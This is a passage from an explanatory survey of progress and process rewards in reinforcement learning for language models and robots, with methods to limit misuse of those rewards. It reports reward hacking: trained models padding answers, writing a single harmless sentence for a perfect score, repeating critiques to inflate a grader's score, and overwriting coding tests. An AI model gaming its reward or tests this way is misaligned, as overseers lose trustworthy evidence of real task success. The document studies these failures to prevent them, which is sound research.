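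Any distortion in the total therefore comes from errors in the estimates. If a network scores each state and the program takes the differences, only an error in the final score matters. For example, if the starting score is 0.2, scoring a wrong final answer 0.9 instead of 0 raises the total from −0.2 to 0.7. The program can prevent this by using the real outcome as the last value. If the network instead predicts each change directly, its errors can add up, so overrating every filler line by 0.01 makes 100 filler lines worth as much as a correct answer.

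### Measuring progress with a different solver

The same cancellation limits how much exact progress rewards can help. Many training methods credit each line with the total reward from that line onwards. For line i, the changes add up to outcome − qᵢ₋₁, and qᵢ₋₁ was fixed before the model wrote that line. Subtracting such a number can reduce random variation, but on average a policy gradient method makes the same lines more likely as it would if it used the outcome alone.

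Setlur and colleagues therefore credit each line only with its own change. They also measure the change with a second policy, which they call the *prover*. Write s for the problem and the text so far, and a for the next line. Q_μ(s, a) is the chance that the prover μ reaches the right answer if it takes over after line a, and V_μ(s) is its chance if it takes over before. The progress made by the line is the advantage

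A_μ(s, a) = Q_μ(s, a) − V_μ(s).

During training, a line becomes more likely in proportion to

Q_π(s, a) + αA_μ(s, a),

where Q_π is the chance that the model in training, π, succeeds after the line, and α is the weight on progress. The outcome therefore still counts, through Q_π.

If the model served as its own prover, the progress term would add nothing new. Since Q_π(s, a) = V_π(s) + A_π(s, a), the formula would become

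V_π(s) + (1 + α)A_π(s, a).

V_π(s) is the same for every line the model could write next, so on average it has no effect. That leaves the usual update for an outcome reward, multiplied by 1 + α.

A good prover is neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a useful line in a solution raises the model's own chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2. Let the prover be the same model, but with K attempts at finishing the solution and the ability to always recognise a right answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

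| Attempts (K) | Chance before the line | Chance after the line | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The useful line makes a bigger difference to the prover's chance of success with four attempts than with one. It makes little difference with 32, because the prover nearly always succeeds anyway. Setlur and colleagues found that four attempts (K = 4) worked best for guiding a search with most of their models.

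A strong prover causes worse problems if the reward is its chance of success rather than the change in that chance. A prover that solves a problem 95% of the time can still do so after the model repeats the question, so repeating the question earns a reward of 0.95. When Setlur and colleagues trained models using strong provers' chances of success as the reward, the models learned only to rephrase the question.

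### How much did the prover help?

Setlur and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task in which a model had to write a hidden sequence of numbers. They used exact values for the progress reward, so estimation errors could not affect the results. The model reached 100% accuracy after 350 rounds of training, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. The progress reward helped only with provers of intermediate strength.

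They then trained two small Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on maths problems. The progress reward came from a network trained to predict the prover's advantage. Compared with outcome reward, it improved accuracy by more than 6% and sample efficiency by 5–6 times according to the paper's summary, or by more than 7% and 6 times according to its results section. The same kind of network improved accuracy by more than 8% when used to guide a search, with no further training of the language model.

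The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both models, including the larger one. The models soon became better at maths than their provers, but the progress reward kept helping. This means a prover doesn't have to be better than the model it helps train.

Progress rewards also seem to have kept the smaller model's attempts more varied. When Setlur and colleagues allowed 64 or more attempts per problem, the version trained on outcomes alone solved fewer problems than the model had solved before reinforcement learning. The version trained with progress rewards solved more than the outcome-trained version at every number of attempts tested, up to 128. A likely reason is that it could learn from useful lines in failed solutions, whereas an outcome reward makes every line of a failed solution less likely.

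The method gives up some protection in return. Like myopic training on an overseer's forecasts, it ignores how an action affects later progress rewards, so those rewards no longer cancel out. Suppose the model can try algebra or geometry. Algebra gives the model a 30% chance of success and leaves the prover's chance unchanged. Geometry gives the model only a 10% chance, because the model usually can't finish the argument, but raises the prover's chance by 0.4. The formula gives algebra 0.3 and geometry 0.1 + 0.4α, so geometry earns the higher reward whenever α is above 0.5, even though the model is less likely to succeed with it.

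Setlur and colleagues prove a lower limit on the model's improvement. The limit rises when the prover's advantages differ clearly between possible lines and falls when those advantages conflict with the model's own. The proof assumes exact values and a simple table of states, so it doesn't show how well a learned network will do.

The experiments are now old, used small models and covered only maths problems with known answers. Training the network also requires many attempts by the prover, whereas checking the final answer does not. The approach had not become standard by 2026. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* found that nearly all methods still assigned credit using the full return.

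### Training on final answers alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a prominent reasoning model whose developers took the simpler approach. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the first version learned from fixed rules that checked whether final answers matched, code ran correctly and text followed a required format. Its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so the developers first trained the next version on thousands of readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language.

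No learned model scored the reasoning steps. According to the survey, the developers used rules because they were a safe way to build reasoning skills while these were still fragile. The developers added a learned reward model only in the last stage, to teach human preferences on a wider range of tasks.

DeepSeek-R1 shows that a language model can learn to reason without step rewards, but this doesn't show that step rewards are unhelpful. If a rule rewards the model by comparing its final answer with the correct one, nobody has to decide where one step ends and the next begins, label the steps, or stop the model from exploiting a reward network's mistakes.

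The training method, called GRPO, also makes good use of final answers. The model answers the same problem several times, and the program compares each reward with the group's average:

credit = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation.

If four of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every word in an answer receives the same credit. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

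How often this happens depends on how good the model already is. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, 16 attempts include at least one success 81% of the time. At 1% this falls to 15%, and at 0.1% to less than 2%. Progress rewards can therefore help most on problems that the model almost never solves. But automatic labels are least useful on these problems, because nearly every attempt to finish the solution fails, whatever the last line was.

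Automatic checks can also be wrong. Shang and colleagues point out that maths rewards usually don't verify the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and that code tests never cover everything. But padding an answer can't collect the same reward twice from these checks, as it can when the program adds up step scores.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (2025) shows a case where adding up step scores went wrong. Lines where the model only thought about the problem scored well, while incorrect steps towards a solution scored badly. Training made the thinking lines more likely and the incorrect steps less likely, so the model learned to write only thinking lines and never solve the problem.

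The paper proposes replacing the sum with a minimum, so that the return from a line is the lowest score among that line and all later ones. If the four lines of a solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the return from every line is 0.1.

| Line | Score | Sum of this and later scores | Lowest of this and later scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
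| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Adding ten lines that each score 0.9 to the start of the solution would raise the total from 2.5 to 11.5 but leave the minimum at 0.1. The minimum also keeps returns on the same scale as the scores, however long the solution is. *Stop Summation* argues that this makes training more stable. When the paper applied the minimum to the same training example, every step became less likely, and the first incorrect step lost the most probability.

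Taking the minimum removes the reward for padding, but it doesn't reward the model for finishing the solution. Adding a line can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. If nothing else rewards a right answer, the model can do best by writing one harmless line and stopping.

### Training on step scores alone

A model did this in an experiment in *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026). They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. Its only reward came from a process reward model, and they tested two such reward models.

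Skywork's reward model estimates the chance of success after each step, and the reward was its score for the last step. Qwen's reward model looks for the first mistake, and the reward was its lowest score for any step.

| Process reward model | Reward during training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% |
| Qwen | Reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | Fell to 0% |

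With the Skywork reward, the language model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With the Qwen reward, it wrote one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stopped. That sentence got a perfect score because it contained no mathematical mistake.

Tiwari and colleagues then tested how much of the Skywork score depended on wording. They had another model rephrase the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the maths. The average score had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, but rephrasing the solutions lowered it to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning either, since accuracy during training stayed close to zero.

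Tests on ordinary solutions showed little sign of this, since rephrasing the solutions changed the score of a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average. The same tests did reveal other weaknesses. Inserting an unjustified assumption lowered the Skywork score by only 0.15 on average, and removing the question lowered the Qwen score by only 0.07. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these models detect fluent reasoning more than correct reasoning.

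The experiment was a harsh test because the language model was small and could solve almost none of the problems. It rarely produced a right answer for any reward to reinforce, and raising the score by other means was much easier. A stronger model, or the same model on easier problems, might have learned some maths from these scores.

The results don't contradict Setlur and colleagues' either. Their models were also rewarded for the outcome, and the progress reward was based on changes in the chance of success. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the final answer affected the reward only through the process reward model's score, much as a robot's reward can depend on an estimator that determines when the task is complete.

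### A critic that repeated itself

Step rewards may be more useful when a model can easily get the right result for the wrong reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that critique two answers and choose the better one. A model that guesses is right half the time, so a correct choice is weak evidence that the critiques are good.

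When choosing between two options, even strong models often picked the right one for bad reasons; Gemini 2.5 Pro did so at a rate of 26%. This was very rare in maths, because a model is unlikely to reach the right number through invalid reasoning. Automatically checking the final answer is therefore a better test of the reasoning in maths than in a two-option choice.

Wang and colleagues used critiques written by people as the standard. Another language model compared the main arguments in the trained model's critique with those in the human one and calculated an *F1 score*. This combines precision, the share of the model's arguments that match, with recall, the share of the human arguments that the model found:

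F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The process reward was 1 if the F1 score exceeded 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The full reward for a correctly formatted critique was

0 for a wrong choice, and 1 + λ × process reward for a right one,

with λ between 0 and 1. For most of the training data there was no human critique, so a second network learned to predict the reward. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of comparisons.

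| Training reward | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Choice only | 61.6% |
| Choice, plus process reward even when the choice is wrong | 62.8% |
| Choice, plus process reward only when the choice is right | 63.4% |

The paper reports 64.8% for the last row, but the seven results it lists average 63.4%. The process reward therefore added about two percentage points, not three. Withholding it after wrong choices accounted for a little over half a point.

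This reward still failed when training went on too long. The model learned to repeat the same critique. Its answers became extremely long and its process reward rose, while its choices got worse.

Repeating a matching argument can raise an F1 score if the grader counts each copy. Suppose the human critique makes two arguments and the model writes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33, which earns no reward. If the model writes the matching argument six times instead of once, six of its nine arguments match. Precision rises to 2/3 and F1 to 0.57, which earns the full process reward even though the model has added no new ideas.

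Giving no process reward after a wrong choice doesn't fully prevent this. Suppose λ is 0.5, the model chooses correctly 75% of the time, and 40% of its critiques that lead to correct choices earn the process reward. Its average reward is 0.75 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.90. If repetition lowers its accuracy to 70% but raises the share of those critiques that earn the process reward to 90%, its average reward rises to 0.70 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.90), or about 1.02, even though it has become worse at the task.

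Wang and colleagues responded by telling the grader to check first whether the model was repeating its arguments. They had already fixed a related exploit that appeared when they used recall as the process reward. Irrelevant arguments in a critique don't lower recall, so the model wrote as many arguments as it could, and its results on other tests got worse.

### Agents that use tools

None of these experiments trained an agent that works through many turns with software tools, so their results apply to such agents only by analogy. These agents act on things outside their own text, for example by searching a mailbox, editing a file or changing a calendar entry. This can make progress easier to measure than in maths, because executable checks like ProCredit's can replace a neural network's estimates.

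Suppose a task has three checks, and the agent gains 1/3 for each check it newly passes and loses 1/3 for each one it breaks. Padding then earns nothing, but the designer has to decide whether the agent keeps the reward for partial success. If it does, an agent that always passes the two easy checks but fails the third earns 0.67 per attempt, while an agent that completes the whole task 60% of the time and otherwise passes no checks averages only 0.60. Adding a reward of 1 for completing the task raises the second agent's average to 1.20 and leaves the first at 0.67. Without this bonus, the agent may learn to do only the easy part, as the language models in Shang and colleagues' experiments sometimes did when one constraint was much easier than the other.

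For agents that already complete some of their tasks, an all-or-nothing check at the end is the safer starting point because it rewards only finished work and doesn't require judging individual turns. Turn-by-turn rewards become more attractive as tasks get longer and agents complete them less often, but they require checks that track real progress. Those checks are harder to write for open-ended work such as research than for a task such as changing a setting.

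Rewarding partial progress doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to cheat. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a language model on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. They found no significant difference in reward hacking between an all-or-nothing reward and one proportional to the number of tests passed. A model that can overwrite the tests can pass all of them as easily as one.

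## How can the speed be kept and the risk limited?

If a task has a reliable success signal, the safest approach is to keep that signal as the reward and use the progress estimate only as a potential. Errors in the estimate then cost training time but don't change the goal. Other methods fade the guidance out, use it to direct exploration, correct the estimator during training or stop training early. They suit different situations, and each leaves some way for a bad estimate to do harm. (BiMI's strict threshold and worst-step scoring are narrower fixes, each aimed at particular ways of earning undeserved reward.)

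### Letting a vision-language model supply the potential

Writing a good potential by hand takes expert knowledge of the task. Müller and Kudenko's system, VLM-PBRS, needs only camera images, the task's success reward and a short description of the goal. Its potential comes from a network that learns to score images from a vision-language model's comparisons. The agent first explores without guidance to collect images. The vision-language model then compares randomly chosen pairs of them, and can return "no preference" for a pair. The cycle repeats as the agent collects new images.

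If r(s) is the network's score, the potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s)),

or zero where an episode ends. The logistic function σ keeps the result between 0 and 0.9. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the potential can never outweigh it.

Wrong answers mostly make the guidance weaker. If the network has to score just two images and the model picks the better one 60% of the time, the best fit gives the better image a potential of about 0.50 and the worse one about 0.40. Moving from the worse image to the better then earns about 0.09. The same move would earn 0.45 if the model were right 90% of the time, but the guidance points the right way in both cases.

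Müller and Kudenko used models small enough to run on a single graphics card and tested the system on seven simulated robot-arm tasks. In five of them, the models' answers were right 55% to 75% of the time, and agents learned faster than with the success reward alone. In the button-pressing task, they even learned faster than with a reward that people had designed using information hidden from the agents. In the other two tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the answers were no better than chance and the potential helped only slightly.

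The most useful comparison is with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns its scores in much the same way but gives them to the agent directly as reward. Müller and Kudenko added these scores to the success reward. The scores helped about as much as the potential in two of the five tasks but made it harder to learn a good policy in the other three.

In another test on the door task, a program with access to the right answers replaced the vision-language model and gave wrong ones at a fixed rate. Agents learned faster when at least 60% of the answers were right. When every answer was wrong, they did worse than agents without shaping at first, but still learned the task and eventually did better. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected guidance may have made exploration more efficient.

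These results agree with the policy-invariance theorem, but all seven tasks ran in simulators that provide an automatic success signal, which many real robots lack.

### Turning advice into a potential

A designer may have advice about actions, such as "go right or down", rather than a score for each state. Rewarding the agent for following such advice can change which policy is best, so in 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any advice into a potential. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found a flaw in the method.

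Let A(s, a) be the reward that the adviser would give for action a in state s. The method treats −A as a reward and learns its return, which it uses as a potential Φ(s, a) for each action in each state. Leaving out randomness, once Φ has settled it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the next action. Rearranging this gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a).

The left side is the shaping reward. It looks like potential-based shaping, but the agent ends up receiving the raw advice.

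The potentials still cancel over an episode, except for −Φ(s, a). This term now differs between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its learned values before choosing an action.

Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that adding back the initial potential was enough, so starting Φ at zero would make the correction unnecessary. Behboudian and colleagues prove that this is true only at the first step, and that the agent has to add back the current potential after that.

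They demonstrated the problem in a grid of four squares, where reaching the goal earned 1 and γ was 0.3. A bad adviser gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. From a square next to the goal, finishing earns 1, but stepping away and coming back over and over earns

1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … = 1.10.

The agent that added back the current potential settled on the shortest route, but the agent using the original method never did, even when it explored more.

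But even with good advice, the corrected method made the agent learn more slowly than an agent with no advice. Suppose the potential of a recommended action was −0.2 when the agent received the shaping reward and has since fallen to −0.5. Shaping raised the action's value by 0.2, and the correction now lowers it by 0.5, so the action looks 0.3 worse than it is.

### Fading the guidance out

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative is *Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping* (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its values Q from the task's reward and learns Φ separately from the advice. It then picks the action with the highest

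Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The minus sign is needed because Φ is the return of the *negative* advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. After that, the advice has no influence, and the agent can correct any bad behavior using the task's reward.

In the four-square grid, agents with PIES found the shortest route despite the bad advice. With good advice, they learned faster than agents with no advice, both in that grid and in two larger tasks (a 20 by 20 grid and balancing a pole on a cart).

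However, Behboudian and colleagues chose the fading speed to suit the quality of the advice. In the small grid, the weight on the advice reached zero after five episodes for the bad adviser and after 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice, and risks fading bad advice too slowly, which prolongs the harm, or good advice too quickly, which loses the benefit.

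Fading also fails if the agent still needs the guidance when it ends. Forbes and colleagues used PIES to fade out a novelty bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, with the bonus's weight reaching zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

Forbes and colleagues got their best result by reversing the schedule. The agent kept its bonus throughout, and they phased in their correction to it. This gave the agent's value estimates time to become accurate before the correction used them. Agents trained this way did better than agents with an ordinary novelty bonus, although the difference was only moderately significant (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each).

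### Counting visits instead of paying for progress

A progress estimate can also guide where the agent explores. In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a short program to measure progress on each task. They gave the model a one-sentence description of the task, a list of the available measurements and a few helper functions, such as one that computes the distance between two objects.

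Their method, ProgressCounts, divides the range of progress into levels, 1,000 by default. It counts how often training has visited each level and pays a bonus proportional to

1/√(number of visits).

If the bonus for the first visit to a level is 1, the bonus for the hundredth is 0.1 and for the ten-thousandth 0.01. An agent that loops back to the same level therefore collects about 199 over 10,000 visits, compared with 10,000 if the bonus stayed at 1. The agent also receives the task's own success reward, which doesn't shrink.

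Sarukkai and colleagues tested this method on 20 tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands. The table compares it with two alternatives. One uses the agent's progress score directly as the reward. The other counts visits to groups of similar states, which a generic method formed without using progress.

| Task | Counts of progress levels | Progress paid directly | Generic counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
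| Kettle | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bottle cap | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Opening a door outward | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Underarm catch | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Average success, all 20 tasks | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

On the bottle cap and door tasks, generic counts worked just as well, so the agent needed help with exploration but not a measure of progress. On the kettle task, it needed both. On the underarm catch, rewarding progress directly worked best.

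The comparison is less clear than it looks because the figures for counting progress levels are averages over five training runs, while those for the alternatives come from single runs. In addition, the direct reward was based on the current level of estimated progress, not the change in it, so the experiment doesn't show whether counting would work better than a difference reward or potential-based shaping.

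ProgressCounts tried four progress functions per task and did slightly better on average than Eureka, which has a language model write complete reward functions and tried 80 of them per task. A rough measure of progress seems easier for a language model to write than a full reward with all its weights.

A bad progress function can still ruin learning. Without the helper functions, the language model included the object's speed in its measure of progress for the underarm catch, and success fell from 0.76 to zero. In another test, the model had to set the levels itself and got the range of values wrong, which reduced success at swinging a cup from 0.97 to zero. Counting limits how much reward an agent can get from a wrong measure, but the agent still spends time exploring differences that don't matter.

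### Lowering scores for unfamiliar images

When the task has no success signal, the estimator must supply the whole reward. In *Progressor*, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make this safer by correcting the estimator as the robot learns.

Progressor looks at three images, showing the start, the present and the goal. It learns from videos of experts, using elapsed time as the label, and predicts both the progress μ and how uncertain that prediction is. The reward is

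μ − 0.4 × (entropy of the prediction),

where the entropy is higher when the prediction is less certain. The robot therefore earns less in situations that the estimator finds hard to judge.

An untrained robot gets into many situations that the expert videos don't show, and the estimator may score some of them far too high. Ayalew and colleagues counter this with *push-back*. During training, they regularly update the estimator to score images from the robot's own attempts at 0.9 times its current estimate, while still training it on the expert videos with the original labels.

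A simplified calculation shows what this does. Suppose expert videos give a certain view the label y, and the robot's own images of that view count k times as much in training. If the estimator minimizes squared error, its estimate x settles where

x = (y + 0.9kx)/(1 + k), which gives x = y/(1 + 0.1k).

A finished task with y = 1 then scores 0.91 if k is 1 and 0.67 if k is 5. A view that appears only in the robot's attempts has no expert label to raise its score, so the score falls towards zero.

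This is useful if the unfamiliar view shows an exploit, but it also penalises good behaviour that looks unusual. If every expert picks the cup up by its rim and the robot learns to use the handle, push-back lowers the robot's scores even though the robot is making real progress. This happens because the estimator's training labels show only which images came from experts, not which attempts worked.

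In a task where the arm had to reach a target, robots succeeded early, but their returns then fell as training continued. The fall was smaller without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back penalised the robots too heavily for behaviour that was already close to the experts'. Their explanation fits the calculation, because a successful robot produces more and more images of the finished task, which raises k.

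Ayalew and colleagues trained robots on six simulated tasks using only Progressor's reward. In opening a drawer and hammering, these robots overtook those trained with three other methods after a tenth of the training. Push-back helped overall, and it made the most difference on harder tasks such as hammering and opening a door.

Push-back leaves two of the main risks in place. Progressor rewards the level of progress, so a robot can still gain by waiting near the end of the task. Push-back also gives little protection when an unfinished task looks finished. If a cup held in front of the sink looks just like a cup in the sink, the expert videos keep its score high.

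### Stopping before the true reward falls

Designers can also accept that the reward is wrong and limit how hard the agent optimises it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines when to stop optimising. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, this often means that performance on the true task improves at first and then gets worse as the agent keeps raising its training reward.

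Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in grid worlds and other small artificial environments, using randomly generated pairs of true and training rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

Their stopping rule represents a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function therefore gives a direction in the space of these lists, and two reward functions have an angle between them. After removing the parts of the rewards that add the same amount to every policy's return, the angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

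Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the training reward and the true reward is at most θ. Let φ be the angle between the latest change in behaviour and the training reward. In the worst case, the change is at an angle of φ + θ to the true reward. It is sure to improve the true reward only if this is below 90°, which is the same as

cos φ > sin θ.

The designer can measure cos φ by dividing the gain in training reward per unit of change in behaviour by the largest such gain possible in any direction. Training should stop when this ratio falls below 0.5 if θ is 30°, or below 0.87 if θ is 60°. The ratio usually reaches the higher threshold much sooner.

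In the experiments, this rule prevented the fall in every case, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. The rule is designed to prevent a fall for every possible true reward within the angle θ, so it often stops when further training would have helped. In about four fifths of the experiments, the reward would not have fallen, so stopping early could only reduce it.

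The rule also depends on knowing the angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the designer underestimates it, the outcome may be as bad as with no early stopping. They suggest estimating θ by having experts judge some of the behaviour. Calculating the frequencies also takes a lot of computation in large environments, so the finding is more useful as evidence that early stopping can work than as a method for training a real robot.

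Potential-based shaping ranks policies in the same order as the task's reward, so the angle between the shaped reward and the task's reward is zero and the rule never requires stopping early. Early stopping matters more when the estimator replaces the task's reward.

### Training each step on a forecast

Karwowski and colleagues also report that true reward falls less for *myopic* agents, which give less weight to later rewards. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, 2025) builds on the same idea. An overseer forecasts how useful each step will be, and training rewards the agent based on that forecast but not on what happens afterwards.

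Suppose the cup robot turns its camera ten steps before the end, so that a false finish scores 0.95. Ordinary training with γ = 0.99 gives that action a credit of 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.86. Under MONA, the credit depends on whether the overseer thinks turning the camera is useful. If the overseer sees no use in it, training doesn't reinforce the action, even though it leads to a high score later.

The drawback is that the agent can't learn a good plan from its results if the overseer doesn't see the value of the early steps. An overseer who thought AlphaGo's Move 37 was a mistake would have trained the program not to play it. MONA also doesn't protect against a single step that fools the overseer. If holding the cup at a certain angle makes the overseer believe the task is nearly done, the agent gets credit for it immediately.

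The forecast is also a kind of progress estimate, so its errors still matter. But the agent can no longer benefit from actions whose only purpose is to raise later scores.

### Checks to run before training

Designers can find many faults in an estimator before an agent exploits them. For example, they can move a robot through a loop that ends where it began and add up the undiscounted changes in estimated progress. The total should be close to zero. If noise gives each loop's total a standard deviation of 0.05, the average over 100 loops has a standard error of 0.005, which is small enough to detect a gain of 0.02 per loop.

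This check matters most for models that compare two images and for estimators that switch on and off. Müller and Kudenko tested the shortest loop by showing vision-language models each pair of images in both orders. One model preferred the second image at least 80% of the time on all four tasks where they used it, although the order shouldn't affect which image a model prefers. Their test supports checking pairs but doesn't cover longer loops.

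Another check is to compare scores for finished and nearly finished states. If the reward is the change in estimated progress, every finished state should score higher than every nearly finished one. Averages can hide overlap, so it is safer to compare the lowest score among the finished states with the highest among the nearly finished ones. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-5 often misclassified near misses as successes, which supports this check.

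People can also stage false finishes, for instance by holding the cup in front of the sink or hiding it behind the gripper. Ayalew and colleagues similarly recorded 20 failed demonstrations for each of four real tasks, including some in which the robot missed a drawer handle or a cup by a few centimetres. On the drawer-opening task, Progressor's scores separated failures from successes more clearly than those of two other reward models. These were ordinary failures, however, and a learning agent may find stranger ones. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, training led a language model to the single harmless sentence that earned a perfect score. A short trial run in a simulator, with the estimator as the only reward, is therefore a useful addition to staged examples.

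The last check is a separate record of true success, which the agent never receives as reward. It has the strongest published support of the four. Müller and Kudenko judged their agents by the simulator's success reward instead of the shaped reward, and Karwowski and colleagues could detect the fall in true performance only because they measured it separately. Where no automatic test exists, people can judge a random sample of attempts. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from 50 attempts has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and one from 200 attempts has a standard error of about 3.5. If the training reward keeps rising while the measured success rate falls, the designer should stop training and look at what the agent is doing.
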